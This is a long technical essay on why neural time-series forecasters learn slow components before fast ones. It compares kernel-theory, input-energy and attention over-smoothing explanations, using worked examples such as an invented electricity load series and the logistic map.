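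The assumption of uniform inputs is easier to relax. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, repeated the analysis for a circle with more training points in some regions than in others. They found that the time needed to learn a wave of frequency k is proportional to k²/p, where p is the local density of points. Where points are four times as dense, the network can therefore learn a wave of twice the frequency in the same time. In one example, the network needed 40 epochs to fit the slow component where points were sparse, and by then it had learned most of the fast component where they were dense. If the same holds for load data, a network could learn the fine detail of ordinary weekdays before the broad shape of a holiday. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) extended the proof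 of the bias to non-uniform data more generally.

Other changes can remove the low-to-high order. Dolean (2026), in *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*, studied shallow ReLU models in which only the output weights learn. The output is then exactly linear in the trained weights, so the exponential law holds without any assumption about width. An ordinary ReLU unit affects the curve everywhere beyond its threshold. Dolean multiplied each unit by a triangular window so that it affected only a short stretch. For models of the same size, this cut the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning rates from 190,000 to 4.5. The windows still helped when the hidden layer was trained too. With another loss, which measures errors in the slope of the curve, the same windows reversed the order, so the models learned high frequencies first.

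*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) describes a related case, in which the network receives its input as a set of sine and cosine waves with randomly chosen frequencies. The usual bias toward low frequencies appears if those frequencies centre on zero, but if they centre on another value, the network learns frequencies near that value before the low ones.

In both results, the bias depends on the particular combination of features, inputs and loss. Gradient descent removes errors with large eigenvalues first, and these are the slowly varying errors only for some combinations. *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* (2026) similarly lists conditions under which a model provably learns the lower of two frequencies first. The order does not depend on using plain gradient descent. Rahaman and colleagues trained with Adam, a variant that adjusts the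 step size for each weight, and *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports the same order for quasi-Newton methods, which also use estimates of the curvature of the loss.

### Two frequencies in one forecaster

All the frequencies in these theorems are input-space frequencies. Xu and colleagues warned that two kinds of frequency are easily confused when the inputs are images. An image with sharp edges contains high frequencies because brightness changes quickly from one pixel to the next. Their frequency principle concerns only the response frequency, which is how fast the network's output changes when the brightness of a given pixel changes. In a forecaster, temporal frequency is how fast the series changes from one time step to the next, and input-space frequency is how fast the forecast changes when the value at a given time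 step changes.

The two kinds of frequency can be related in practice. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found that the spectral bias of image classifiers is sensitive to the low frequencies that prevail in natural images. But a theorem about one kind doesn't automatically apply to the other, and work on forecasting often ignores the difference. For instance, Yu and colleagues measured how well foundation models forecast slow and fast waves in time, and related this frequency bias to the NTK theorems.

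When the network's only input is time, the two senses coincide and the learning times apply directly. In the invented load series, the daily swing has frequency 4 and the 3-hour ripple has frequency 32. Suppose a wide two-layer network is trained to output the load from the hour, encoded as a position on a circle. Basri and colleagues' eigenvalues for these two frequencies differ by a factor of 77, so when the network has learned 95% of the swing, 96% of the ripple is still missing. Stopping training at this point produces the kind of smooth curve that people associate with spectral bias.

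### Copying yesterday

A forecaster that receives past values can continue the 3-hour ripple by copying, and the same method works for the whole load series. Both waves repeat every 24 hours, so the forecast for any of the next 24 hours can be the value from 24 hours earlier. For the next hour, with the 96 past values numbered from the oldest to the latest, the rule is

forecast = x₇₃.

This function is linear, so its graph is a tilted plane. A ReLU network needs only two units to represent it, one for positive values of x₇₃ and one for negative values.

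The rule would be the same linear function if the daily pattern were a square wave, a sawtooth or a single spike at seven every morning. It exactly reproduces any pattern that repeats every 24 hours, however jagged, including all its harmonics.

Rahaman and colleagues found a less extreme version of this effect. They placed their training inputs on a closed curve in the plane and trained a network to fit waves of 20 to 200 cycles along it. The usual bias was strong when the curve was a circle. It weakened when they bent the circle into a flower shape, and weakened further as they added petals. On a curve with many petals, the input moves back and forth quickly, so a fairly smooth function of the input can produce a fast wave along the curve.

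A lookback window that slides along a series behaves like a point on the flower. At each time step, its 96 values give a position in a 96-dimensional space, and this position traces a curve over time. Every coordinate is a past value of the load, so it contains the ripple. The network does not have to create the fast oscillation because the inputs already contain it.

The kernel theory would apply to this case if the windows were scaled to unit length and spread uniformly over a sphere. The eigenvectors would then be spherical harmonics, the counterpart of sine waves on a sphere, and harmonics of degree 1 are linear functions of the inputs. Cao and colleagues gave a lower bound for the eigenvalues that, for low degrees and many inputs, is proportional to d^(1−k), where k is the degree and d is the dimension of the sphere. For a window of 96 values, d is 95, so the guaranteed rate of learning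 falls by a factor of 95 with each further degree. Linear functions therefore have the highest guaranteed rate of any harmonics above degree 0, which is constant.

All linear rules also share the same eigenvalue. The rules that pick out the 3-hour ripple and the daily swing from the window are both linear. If inputs were uniform, as the theorem assumes, a network would learn them at the same speed despite their different temporal frequencies. Real windows are far from uniform, since most of their variation lies along slow waves. Any difference in speed between the two rules must then come from how the training data's energy is distributed across frequencies, which is a separate explanation.

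### Forecasting a chaotic series

The theorem has much more force when the future depends on the past through a function that is itself complicated. A standard example is the logistic map, a simple rule that produces a chaotic series:

x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t)).

Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.64, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82, 0.59 and so on. For a typical starting value, the series never settles into a repeating cycle. It has no noise, so the current value determines every later value.

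The function that forecasts one step ahead is a parabola with a single hump between 0 and 1. Forecasting two steps ahead means applying this function to its own output, which produces a graph with two humps. Each further step doubles the number of humps, so a forecast h steps ahead needs a function with 2^(h−1) humps, or 16 for five steps and 512 for ten.

A change of variable connects this directly to the circle. Write the current value as x = (1 − cos φ)/2, where φ is an angle. One application of the map doubles the angle, so the value h steps ahead is

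(1 − cos(2^h φ))/2.

Apart from a constant, the target is a pure wave of frequency 2^h. If a wide two-layer network receives the angle as a point on the circle, and the training points cover the circle evenly, the square law applies, so each additional step ahead takes about four times as long to learn. Learning to forecast ten steps ahead takes about a thousand times as long as learning to forecast five.

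The temporal frequencies have not changed at all. The values to be forecast at ten steps are the same series as the values to be forecast at one step, only shifted in time, so their power spectra are the same. What has changed is how rapidly the correct answer varies with the input. A network that stops training early will fail at the longer horizon even though it handled the same temporal frequencies at the shorter one. (A model that learns the one-step parabola and feeds its own forecasts back in needs only the single hump, although its errors then grow along the way.)

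A forecaster can predict a regular cycle, however fast, by learning a simple function such as the daily copying rule. For a chaotic system such as the logistic map, the function it must learn becomes more complicated as the horizon grows. Input-space spectral bias is therefore a good explanation for poor long-range forecasts of chaotic series, but it does not by itself explain why a forecaster would miss the 3-hour ripple.

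### Networks that output a whole window

Most forecasting models return all H future values at once, whereas the theorems on the circle concern a single output. Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, studied networks that turn one list of numbers into another. In their physics task, the input was the force at each point along a line, and the output was the solution of Poisson's equation at the same points. Frequency here means how quickly the output varies along the list, which corresponds to temporal frequency within a forecast.

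They computed the kernel, including the effect of the Adam optimiser, from the network's actual state late in training, so they did not need to assume infinite width. The remaining error was again mainly in the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. In fully connected networks, however, each of those eigenvectors mixed slow and fast sine waves so thoroughly that it looked like a random direction, and no frequency had its own learning rate.

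Apart from the lowest frequencies, the absolute error of a fully connected network with a smooth activation was about the same at every frequency and fell at the same pace during training. The true solutions had much less energy at high frequencies. Where their amplitude was smaller than the error, the relative error exceeded 100%, and it kept growing with frequency. A plot of relative errors would therefore look like classic spectral bias, even though the network had learned the high frequencies no more slowly than the rest.

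Networks that work directly on Fourier coefficients behaved differently. In a linear version trained on smooth inputs, each eigenvector was a single sine wave, and the network learned the high frequencies last. Ainslie and colleagues traced the slow learning at those frequencies to the training inputs, which contained very little high-frequency energy.

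## Second explanation: training favours whatever carries most energy

Forecasters may also be slow to learn fast components because those components carry little energy in the training data. On this view, gradient descent fits the strongest components of a series first, whatever their frequency, and forecasters look biased towards low frequencies because most real series have most of their energy there.

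Piao and colleagues built this view into their definition of frequency bias, which uses the amplitude of each component but not its frequency. They divide the amplitude of each key component by the sum of all the key amplitudes, and call a forecaster biased if components with a larger share have a smaller relative error.

### Learning speed in a linear forecaster

The idea is easiest to derive for a linear forecaster, which multiplies the lookback window x by a matrix of weights W to get the forecast. Suppose the series averages zero. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the window, whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of the window's i-th and j-th values. Let W* be the weights with the lowest expected squared error. The true future is then

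y = W*x + r,

where the remainder r has no correlation with the window.

The loss is half the expected value of |Wx − y|², and its gradient with respect to the weights is

(W − W*)Σ.

The remainder has dropped out. Unpredictable noise raises the loss, but it does not change the average direction of training. If the steps are small, the weights follow

W(t) − W* = (W₀ − W*) exp(−Σt),

where W₀ is the starting matrix and t is the number of steps times the step size. Ainslie and colleagues derive the same equation for a linear model of a physical system without noise.

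An eigenvector q of Σ is a pattern in the window, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance of that pattern's strength from one window to the next. Multiplying both sides by q gives

(W(t) − W*)q = exp(−λt)(W₀ − W*)q.

The error in the forecaster's response to a pattern therefore shrinks at a rate equal to the pattern's variance. A pattern that hardly varies in the training windows has little effect on the loss, so it produces only small corrections to the weights.

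In a stationary series, one whose statistics stay the same over time, the covariance of two values depends only on how far apart they are. If the window were a closed ring, the eigenvectors of Σ would be exact sine and cosine waves, like those of the kernel on the circle. A real window has two ends, but they matter less as it gets longer, so the eigenvectors of a long window are close to sine waves and the eigenvalues follow the power spectrum. The forecaster therefore learns its response to each frequency at a speed proportional to the energy at that frequency.

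The derivation does not assume hidden layers, attention or activation functions. Sun and colleagues asked whether frequency bias should be common in forecasters such as DLinear, which have no activation functions. The covariance of the window is a reason to expect it there.

### Two examples

In the invented load series, the daily swing has a variance of 200 MW² and the 3-hour ripple has a variance of 2 MW². Because the ripple has a hundredth of the variance, it takes a hundred times as long to learn. When the forecaster has removed 95% of its error on the swing, 97% of its error on the ripple remains. If the weights started at zero, the forecast at that point contains 95% of the swing and 3% of the ripple.

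Real series also contain irregular variation at every frequency. A simple model for this is the first-order autoregression, in which each value is a fixed fraction ρ of the previous one plus fresh noise. Its power at angular frequency ω is proportional to

1 / (1 − 2ρ cos ω + ρ²).

With ρ = 0.9, this is 100 for the slowest variation (ω = 0) and 0.277 for the fastest (ω = π), a ratio of 361. *Transform-domain adaptive filters*, an analysis of linear filters that adjust their weights as data arrive, gives the general ratio as (1+ρ)²/(1−ρ)² for long windows. With ρ = −0.9, neighbouring values tend to have opposite signs and the spectrum is reversed, so the same linear forecaster would learn the fastest variation 361 times sooner than the slowest.

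The example also shows how a half-trained forecaster behaves. For ρ = 0.9, the best one-step forecast is 0.9 times the latest value, so all the weight should be on that value. When training starts from zero, the first weights are proportional to the covariance of each past value with the latest one, so they fall by only 10% with each step back in time. The early forecast is therefore a weighted average of many recent values, which smooths out fast variation. The weights concentrate on the latest value only as training continues.

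Larger steps cannot fix the imbalance, because gradient descent diverges if the step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. At half that limit, the error in a component with a hundredth of the strongest component's energy shrinks by 1% per step, so it takes about 300 steps to fall by 95%. For the fastest variation in the autoregression, the same reduction takes about 1,080 steps.

These numbers are not very large. In *Amplifier* (2025), Fei, Yi and colleagues trained their forecaster for ten epochs with batches of 128 or 256 windows. Their Electricity dataset has 26,304 hourly values, which allows at most about 2,060 steps. In this idealised calculation, that is enough to learn any component with more than about 1/700 of the strongest one's energy, or 1/26 of its amplitude. The ripple has a tenth of the swing's amplitude, so the model would learn it well before training ended.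 Unless the step size is far from ideal, unequal energy can therefore explain the order of learning more easily than why a regular component of moderate strength is still missing at the end.

### Energy in the inputs and energy in the targets

In Rahaman and colleagues' curve-fitting experiment, giving fast waves more energy did not help networks learn them sooner. The linear forecaster seems to contradict this, but the two cases differ in where the energy is.

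In curve fitting, the input is a position and only the target contains waves. Their energy determines the size of the initial error but not how fast it shrinks. In forecasting, the input contains waves too. For a linear forecaster, the gradient of an output with respect to its weights is the input window itself, so the neural tangent kernel for two windows is their dot product, x_i · x_j. A wave with ten times the amplitude contributes a hundred times as much to that product.

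Ainslie and colleagues analyse a curve-fitting model that represents a curve as a sum of fixed sine waves and learns only their amplitudes. If the training points are evenly spaced, the waves all have equal energy as inputs to the model, and it learns every amplitude at the same rate, however strong each wave is in the target.

*Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) extends the result for linear models to many layers. Principal components are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance, and gradient descent again learns the weights for the strongest ones first. The paper also tests nonlinear image classifiers, which tend to learn the same images in a similar order. This tendency weakened after whitening, which rescales the images so that all principal components have equal variance. The paper treats the effect as distinct from spectral bias, and suggests that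 energy may matter more early in training and spectral bias more later.

### Swapping the strong and weak components

The energy explanation fits a synthetic experiment by Piao and colleagues. The order of PatchTST's errors reversed when the fast wave, rather than the slow one, was the strongest. Both series contained the same three frequencies, so any preference for slow waves as such was too weak to outweigh the difference in energy.

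Energy could also plausibly explain the sizes of the errors. When the slow wave was the strongest, the error was about 0.01 on that wave and 0.95 on the fast one. A linear forecaster trained from zero would reach both values at the same time if the strong wave had about 90 times the energy of the weak one, or 9.5 times its amplitude. For the reversed series, however, Piao and colleagues describe only the order of the errors. Comparing learning speeds would show more, because if energy were the only influence, PatchTST should learn a strong fast wave as quickly as an equally strong slow one.

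Fei and colleagues ran a similar test on more models. They generated two signals with opposite distributions of energy and gave them to two Transformers (iTransformer and PatchTST) and two linear models (DLinear and RLinear). The components the forecasts missed were always the weak ones, whichever end of the spectrum they were at. The linear models matter most here because they have no attention that could filter out fast variation. The evidence is plotted spectra for two signals, so it does not show how large the errors were or how much they varied between runs.

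In a second experiment, Piao and colleagues tried to remove the imbalance. They took a real series and moved four strong slow components to the middle of its spectrum, keeping the noise. Before each window entered the Transformer, they computed its DFT, made the amplitudes equal, and applied the inverse transform. The forecasts improved on three of the four components, but the relative errors remained high.

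The energy explanation, at least in its linear form, predicts a better result than the one observed. If all the components have equal energy in the window, a linear forecaster learns them at equal speed, even when their energies in the target differ. Noise in the series may account for some of the remaining error. But the errors fell markedly when Piao and colleagues gave the Transformer the rescaled Fourier coefficients directly, without converting them back into a series. This changed the form of the input but not the energies, so the form must matter too.

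### The argument from the loss

Fei and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument about the energy of the target. An untrained network usually produces outputs close to zero, so its initial squared error on each component is roughly the component's squared amplitude. In the load series, the swing accounts for 200 of the 202 MW² of initial loss, so reducing the error on the swing is the quickest way to reduce the total.

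This is true of the initial loss, but it does not follow that the network will learn the ripple slowly. In curve fitting, a strong component also dominates the initial loss, yet the network can learn a weaker one first.

Their second theorem is meant to fill this gap. It treats the amplitude, frequency and phase of each component as if they were the network's trainable parameters. In the resulting equations, the updates to frequency and phase are proportional to the component's current amplitude in the forecast, so they are smaller for weak components. The amplitude update has no such factor, and Fei and colleagues argue only informally that poor updates to frequency and phase hold it back.

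This argument has two problems. Ordinary forecasters have no separate parameters for the frequency and phase of each component. The proof also assumes that strong components already have larger amplitudes in the forecast, whereas the first theorem assumes that all the amplitudes start small. The covariance argument is more reliable because it uses the actual weights of a linear model.

Their remedy is to flip the spectrum of the window, so that the slowest frequency swaps with the fastest, and add the flipped copy to the original. The forecaster then receives a series with strong components at both ends of the spectrum. At the output, a learned linear layer estimates the extra components' contribution and subtracts it.

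However, flipping does not amplify every weak component. In a 96-hour window of the load series, the frequencies run from k = 0 to k = 48. Flipping copies the swing at k = 4 to k = 44 and the ripple at k = 32 to k = 16. Neither copy lands on k = 32, so the ripple is no stronger than before. Where a strong copy does land on a weak component, it adds energy but no information about that component.

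At a 96-step horizon, removing the technique from Amplifier raised the MSE from 0.371 to 0.393 on ETTh1 and from 0.156 to 0.184 on a weather dataset. The technique therefore helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of energy. The linear layer that removes the extra components also gives the model a second route from the past to the forecast, and removing the technique removes that route too. On Traffic, Amplifier's average MSE was 0.482, against 0.428 for iTransformer. Fei and colleagues attribute the higher error to the dataset's strong regular cycles, which already have high energy.

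### Correlated inputs in Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

If the energy of the inputs matters, it should also affect architectures with little spectral bias. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) provide a test. An ordinary network multiplies each value by a weight and applies a fixed activation function to the sum, whereas a KAN passes each value through a learnable curve on each connection and adds up the results. Each curve is made of small overlapping bumps that each affect only a short stretch of it, much like the windowed units in Dolean's experiment.

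Earlier theoretical work predicted that KANs would have little spectral bias. It measured the bias by the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue governing training, excluding directions that do not affect the output. This ratio is at most a constant times the number of inputs for a single-layer KAN, however many bumps its curves contain, whereas it grows as the fourth power of the width for a two-layer ReLU network. But the KAN result assumes independent inputs, and the values in a lookback window are usually strongly correlated.

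*Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* repeats the calculation for correlated inputs. An exact answer would need the covariance between every bump at one time step and every bump at another. The paper replaces this with a simpler product, the correlation between the two raw values times the covariance of the bumps at a single time step. With R as the correlation matrix of the window, the condition number is then at least

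λ_max(R) / (2λ_min(R)).

For the autoregression with ρ = 0.9, this lower bound approaches about 180 as the window lengthens. The largest eigenvalues of R usually belong to smooth patterns and the smallest to oscillating ones, so the KAN should learn its responses to slow variation first.

The approximation is exact for independent inputs, but it can overstate the effect for curved functions. For instance, if two Gaussian values have a correlation of 0.9, their squares have a correlation of 0.81, but the approximation would still use 0.9 for the squares.

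The experiments used autoregressive series of 5,000 values, with 3, 6 or 15 past values as inputs and 100 runs at each level of correlation. The network did not predict the next value of the series. Its target was an artificial function of the window,

sin(u) + sin(3v) + sin(6v) + noise,

where u is a sum of the inputs and v is a combination that follows the pattern 1, −2, 1. The sum responds to slow variation and the pattern to fast variation. The study rescaled both to unit variance.

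As ρ rose from 0.1 to 0.8, the KAN still learned the first term well, but its errors on the other two grew rapidly. With 15 inputs, it almost completely failed to learn them. This fits the change in energy. With three inputs and patterns of equal vector length, the smooth pattern has 1.3 times the variance of the oscillating one at ρ = 0.1 and 17 times at ρ = 0.8.

But two kinds of frequency change together in this design. The slow pattern appears only in the smoothest term, sin(u), and the fast pattern only in the two terms that oscillate more, so their effects are hard to distinguish. Stronger correlation also shrinks the raw value of v, and the rescaling that compensates for this makes the target vary faster with the inputs. With three inputs, this raises the input-space frequency of the second and third terms by a factor of 2.4 between ρ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8. Some of the growing error may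 therefore come from the ordinary spectral bias of curve fitting.

### The cosine-transform remedy

The proposed remedy is to apply a discrete cosine transform (DCT) to the window, which is similar to the DFT but uses only cosines, and then scale each coefficient to unit variance. With this change, the KAN learned all three terms well at every level of correlation. For three inputs, the final MSE was about a tenth of its previous value.

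The scaling is an essential part of the method. The DCT by itself only rotates the coordinates, which leaves the eigenvalues of the covariance unchanged. It gathers most of the variance of each slow or fast pattern into its own coefficient, and the scaling can then make the variances equal. *Transform-domain adaptive filters* calculates how well this works for a long window of a first-order autoregression:

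| Treatment of the inputs | Ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue | Value at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1+ρ)²/(1−ρ)² | 361 |
| DFT, then equal power | (1+ρ)/(1−ρ) | 19 |
| DCT, then equal power | 1+ρ | 1.9 |

For a linear forecaster, the DCT and scaling would thus remove nearly all the difference in learning speed. In the KAN experiments, the DCT also computed the combinations u and v that appear in the target. The DCT of three values a, b and c has coefficients proportional to a + b + c, a − c and a − 2b + c, and the first and last of these are u and v. The same is true for 6 and 15 inputs.

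After the transform, the target is a sum of simple curves, each depending on one input. KANs represent this kind of function most easily, so the transform would make the target easier to learn even if the original inputs were uncorrelated. The improvement therefore does not show how much of the KAN's difficulty came from correlation. A better test would use combinations of inputs that are not DCT coefficients.

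### The same networks with smooth and white inputs

Ainslie and colleagues ran the most direct test of input energy, because they could change that energy without changing the correct answer. They used Poisson's equation, −u″ = f, which can describe the shape u of a stretched string under a small force f, and specified the force at 128 points. When the shape and force are written as sums of sine waves, the k-th wave in the shape is the k-th wave in the force divided by roughly π²k².

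They trained each network on two kinds of force, which they call smooth and white forcing. In smooth forcing, the variance of the k-th wave is 1/k⁴, so the tenth wave has a ten-thousandth of the variance of the first. In white forcing, all the waves have the same variance. The linear derivation predicts that a network will learn the slow waves first under smooth forcing and all of them at the same rate under white forcing.

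White forcing gives the inputs equal energy at all frequencies, but the target solutions still have much less energy at high frequencies because the equation weakens fast waves. If target energy determined the learning speed, the networks should still learn the slow waves first.

Tests on a four-layer network without activation functions confirmed that the inputs matter. Under white forcing, the network's error fell to the limit of the computer's arithmetic by about step 4,000. Under smooth forcing, the same network still had a root mean squared error of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ after 12,000 steps, which lay in the slow directions of the kernel.

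Even when white forcing equalised the input energy, a nonlinear network of the same size, with the smooth activation function GELU, stopped improving at an error far above the arithmetic limit. Ainslie and colleagues traced this to the coupling that shared weights create between training examples. About 60% of the squared error was in directions along which the error shrank by less than one part in 100,000 per step. When they removed the coupling from the kernel, none of the error was in directions that slow. The energy explanation is therefore incomplete even for this noise-free problem.

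### A flat error that looks like spectral bias

The fully connected networks' absolute error was nearly flat across frequencies even under smooth forcing. This is compatible with the linear derivation, which concerns the frequency of the input. A network that has not learned its response to a weak fast wave can produce an error at any output frequency. The wave is missing from the output if the network's weights started at zero, but it can trigger a random response across the whole spectrum if they started at random values.

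The relative error grows faster with frequency under smooth forcing than under white forcing. Under smooth forcing, the GELU network's root mean squared error was 4.2 × 10⁻⁵. The true amplitude is about 0.1 for the first wave but falls as 1/k⁴, so it drops below the error at around the seventh wave. Beyond that point, each doubling of the frequency multiplies the relative error by 16. Under white forcing, the amplitude falls only as 1/k², so each doubling multiplies the relative error by four.

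Ainslie and colleagues found that the fully connected networks reached their final error at almost the same step for all waves with amplitudes below that error. For the networks based on Fourier coefficients, that step varied by a factor of about ten.

Suppose a load forecast has an error of 0.5 MW at every frequency. The relative error is 2.5% on the 20 MW swing, 25% on the 2 MW ripple and 500% on a component of 0.1 MW. The forecast contains too much fast variation because the error is larger than the weakest true components, so it would look rougher than a typical biased forecast, which looks smooth.

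A flat error could therefore explain high-frequency errors above 100%, such as those in Sun and colleagues' table of ten forecasters, if those figures are relative. It is a poor explanation for a forecast that leaves out the ripple or for PatchTST's failure to learn the weak fast wave.

### From Poisson's equation to forecasting

The result about input energy carries over well to linear forecasters, because they also turn one list of numbers into another and noise in the future values does not affect the average direction of training. But a forecaster that continues a regular cycle has to preserve its amplitude, whereas Poisson's equation weakens fast waves. In a stationary series, the future has the same spectrum as the past, so if the absolute error were the same at every frequency, the relative error would grow with frequency only as fast as the series' own amplitudes fall.

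White forcing has no direct counterpart in forecasting from past values. If a stationary series has equal energy at all frequencies, its values are uncorrelated, so a linear forecaster cannot predict anything from them. Researchers can equalise the energy of the inputs by rescaling them, as in the DCT method, but they cannot find a linearly predictable series that has equal energy to begin with.

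The flat error is harder to transfer to forecasting. Ainslie and colleagues generated 512 new examples with exact answers at every step, about six million in total, whereas forecasting models train on a limited set of noisy windows and go through it a few times. The GELU network's flat error was also only about 0.04% of the slowest wave's amplitude, which unpredictable variation in a real forecast could easily hide. The Poisson experiments do not show how large the error would be after a short training run on noisy data.

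### What Adam changes

The linear derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but most of these experiments used Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, plus a small constant, so weights with small gradients change more than they otherwise would. Whether this helps the model learn weak components depends on what the weights represent.

In an ordinary linear forecaster, each weight belongs to a time step in the window. In a stationary series, all the time steps have the same variance, so the gradients are of similar size and Adam rescales them all by about the same factor. Fast patterns in the window therefore remain slow to learn. Fei et al. and the KAN study both used Adam, and their standard models still had the most trouble with the weak components.

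If each weight belongs to one frequency, Adam can cancel most of a weak component's disadvantage, because it divides the component's small gradients by their own size. Ainslie and colleagues found that this correction had largely disappeared by the end of their training runs. In the two nonlinear networks, between 93.5% and 99.9% of the weights had gradients smaller than Adam's constant of 10⁻⁸. Adam was then dividing almost all the gradients by the same number, so the energy of the inputs again determined the order of learning.

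Forecasters are unlikely to reach that stage, because their training data contain noise and random differences between batches should keep the gradients well above 10⁻⁸. A forecaster with separate weights for each Fourier coefficient should therefore benefit from Adam's correction throughout training, and favour high-energy frequencies less than one whose weights correspond to time steps.

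## Third explanation: attention and patching remove fast variation

Both explanations so far concern the speed of learning, so if either is right, a network trained for long enough would eventually learn the fast components too. The third explanation is that a Transformer's architecture weakens fast variation every time a series passes through it, however long the model has trained, because its attention layers work by averaging.

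### Attention as a weighted average

An attention layer receives a list of tokens, each a vector of numbers. It uses learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The dot product of a token's query with each token's key gives a set of scores. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to one. The token's output is the average of all the values, using these weights.

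Suppose there are four tokens in time order, arranged in a ring so that the last is next to the first, and each value is a single number. Each token has a score of 1.61 with itself, 0.69 with its two neighbours and 0 with the token opposite. The exponentials are 5, 2, 2 and 1, so the weights are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. If the values are 16, 8, 12 and 4, the output for the first token is

0.5 × 16 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.1 × 12 + 0.2 × 4 = 11.6.

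The four values are the sum of an average of 10, a slow wave (2, 2, −2, −2) and a fast wave (4, −4, 4, −4). The layer leaves the average alone, multiplies the slow wave by 0.4 and multiplies the fast wave by 0.2. Repeating it gives:

| Attention layers | Tokens | Average | Slow wave | Fast wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16, 8, 12, 4 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 11.6, 10, 10, 8.4 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 10.48, 10.16, 9.84, 9.52 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
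| 3 | 10.16, 10.10, 9.90, 9.84 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

The fast wave starts twice as large as the slow one and ends a quarter as large. By then the four tokens are almost equal, which researchers call over-smoothing.

### The theorem from vision Transformers

The argument came to forecasting from image recognition. A vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Adding layers to these models stopped helping at some point, and in one early experiment a 32-layer model did worse than a 24-layer one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, proving that any matrix of softmax weights, applied repeatedly to the same values, leaves only a constant.

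The proof uses the Perron–Frobenius theorem. If a matrix has only positive entries and each row sums to 1, its largest eigenvalue is 1, and the matching eigenvector is the pattern in which all tokens are equal. Every other pattern has an eigenvalue smaller than 1 in size, so it shrinks as the matrix is applied repeatedly. Wang and colleagues extended the result to stacks of layers with different weights.

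The theorem is weaker than it sounds because of how Wang and colleagues define a low-pass filter. They use the term for any operation that preserves only the constant part when repeated forever, and they count everything else as high-frequency. The daily swing in the invented load series is then as "high-frequency" as the 3-hour ripple, and the theorem does not show which fades first.

In the four-token example, the fast wave fades first because each token gives more weight to each neighbour than to the opposite token. If each token instead gave 0.4 to itself and 0.2 to each of the others, one layer would shrink both waves to a fifth of their size. If it gave 0.49 to itself, 0.49 to the opposite token and 0.01 to each neighbour, one layer would remove the slow wave completely and keep 96% of the fast one.

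That last pattern is sensible for a forecaster to learn, because the token opposite is exactly one fast cycle away, and a model would continue a regular ripple by attending one cycle back. A forecaster of the load series could likewise put most of its attention weight on the token from 24 hours earlier, which would preserve both the swing and the ripple.

Nor does the theory guarantee much about a single layer. Wang and colleagues give an upper limit on how much variation survives one attention layer. It is the size of the value matrix (its largest stretching factor) times

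√( n·e^(2α) / (e^(2α) + n − 1) ),

where n is the number of tokens and α is the largest score in absolute value. This square root is never below 1. Even when all the scores are zero, so that the layer takes a plain average and removes all variation, it equals exactly 1. The limit therefore guarantees a loss only if the value matrix is small enough.

### Residual connections and feed-forward layers

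*Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!* (2023) cites a proof that tokens tend to become multiples of a single vector, but the proof is for attention without the other parts of a Transformer. One of those parts, the residual connection, adds a layer's input to its output, so the original values bypass the averaging. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes this as reinforcing each token with its own representation, which slows the mixing.

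The four-token example shows how much difference this makes. Here are the factors by which one layer multiplies each component:

| Layer | Average | Slow wave | Fast wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Attention with a residual connection | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| The same, with the attention output multiplied by −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

With a residual connection, the fast wave grows from 4 to 4.8 instead of shrinking, but the average doubles, so the wave falls from 40% of the average to 24%. Wang and colleagues argued more generally that residual connections and feed-forward layers amplify slow and fast content by the same factor, so attention still reduces the fast content's share as the network gets deeper.

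The last row of the table shows what that argument misses. After averaging the tokens, a Transformer multiplies the result by learned matrices, and these can reverse its sign. The layer then subtracts the average from each token instead of adding it, which preserves the fast wave best. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, worked out the general rule. Each pattern grows or shrinks by a factor of

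1 + hλ,

where λ is an eigenvalue of the attention weights and h is an eigenvalue of the learned matrices that follow. If every h is positive, the constant pattern wins in the end, but if every h lies between −1 and 0, the winner is the pattern with the smallest λ.

This analysis assumes that all layers have identical weights and leaves out normalisation and feed-forward layers. Dovonon and colleagues therefore also examined trained models, measuring the ratio of the variation among tokens to their average. The larger image models became smoother with depth, a small image model became less smooth, and a language model alternated between the two. Attention layers lowered the ratio in five of the seven standard models for which they list figures by layer type. Feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and so do no averaging, raised it in six of the seven.

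Forecasters are also much shallower than the networks in these theorems. The Transformer in *Dualformer* (Bai and Kawahara, 2026) has three encoder layers. With a residual connection and the example's weights, three layers would reduce the fast wave by 37% relative to the slow one, a noticeable loss but one that later layers could easily correct.

### When tokens are not time steps

The four tokens above were single moments in time. In most forecasting Transformers they are something else, which changes what the averaging removes.

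Suppose the model cuts the load series into 12-hour patches and embeds each one with a linear layer. Every patch contains the same four cycles of the ripple, so the ripple adds the same vector to every token, and averaging the tokens leaves it unchanged. The daily swing reverses from each patch to the next, so averaging cancels it. Attention that mixes the patches evenly would therefore preserve the fast ripple and remove the slow daily swing.

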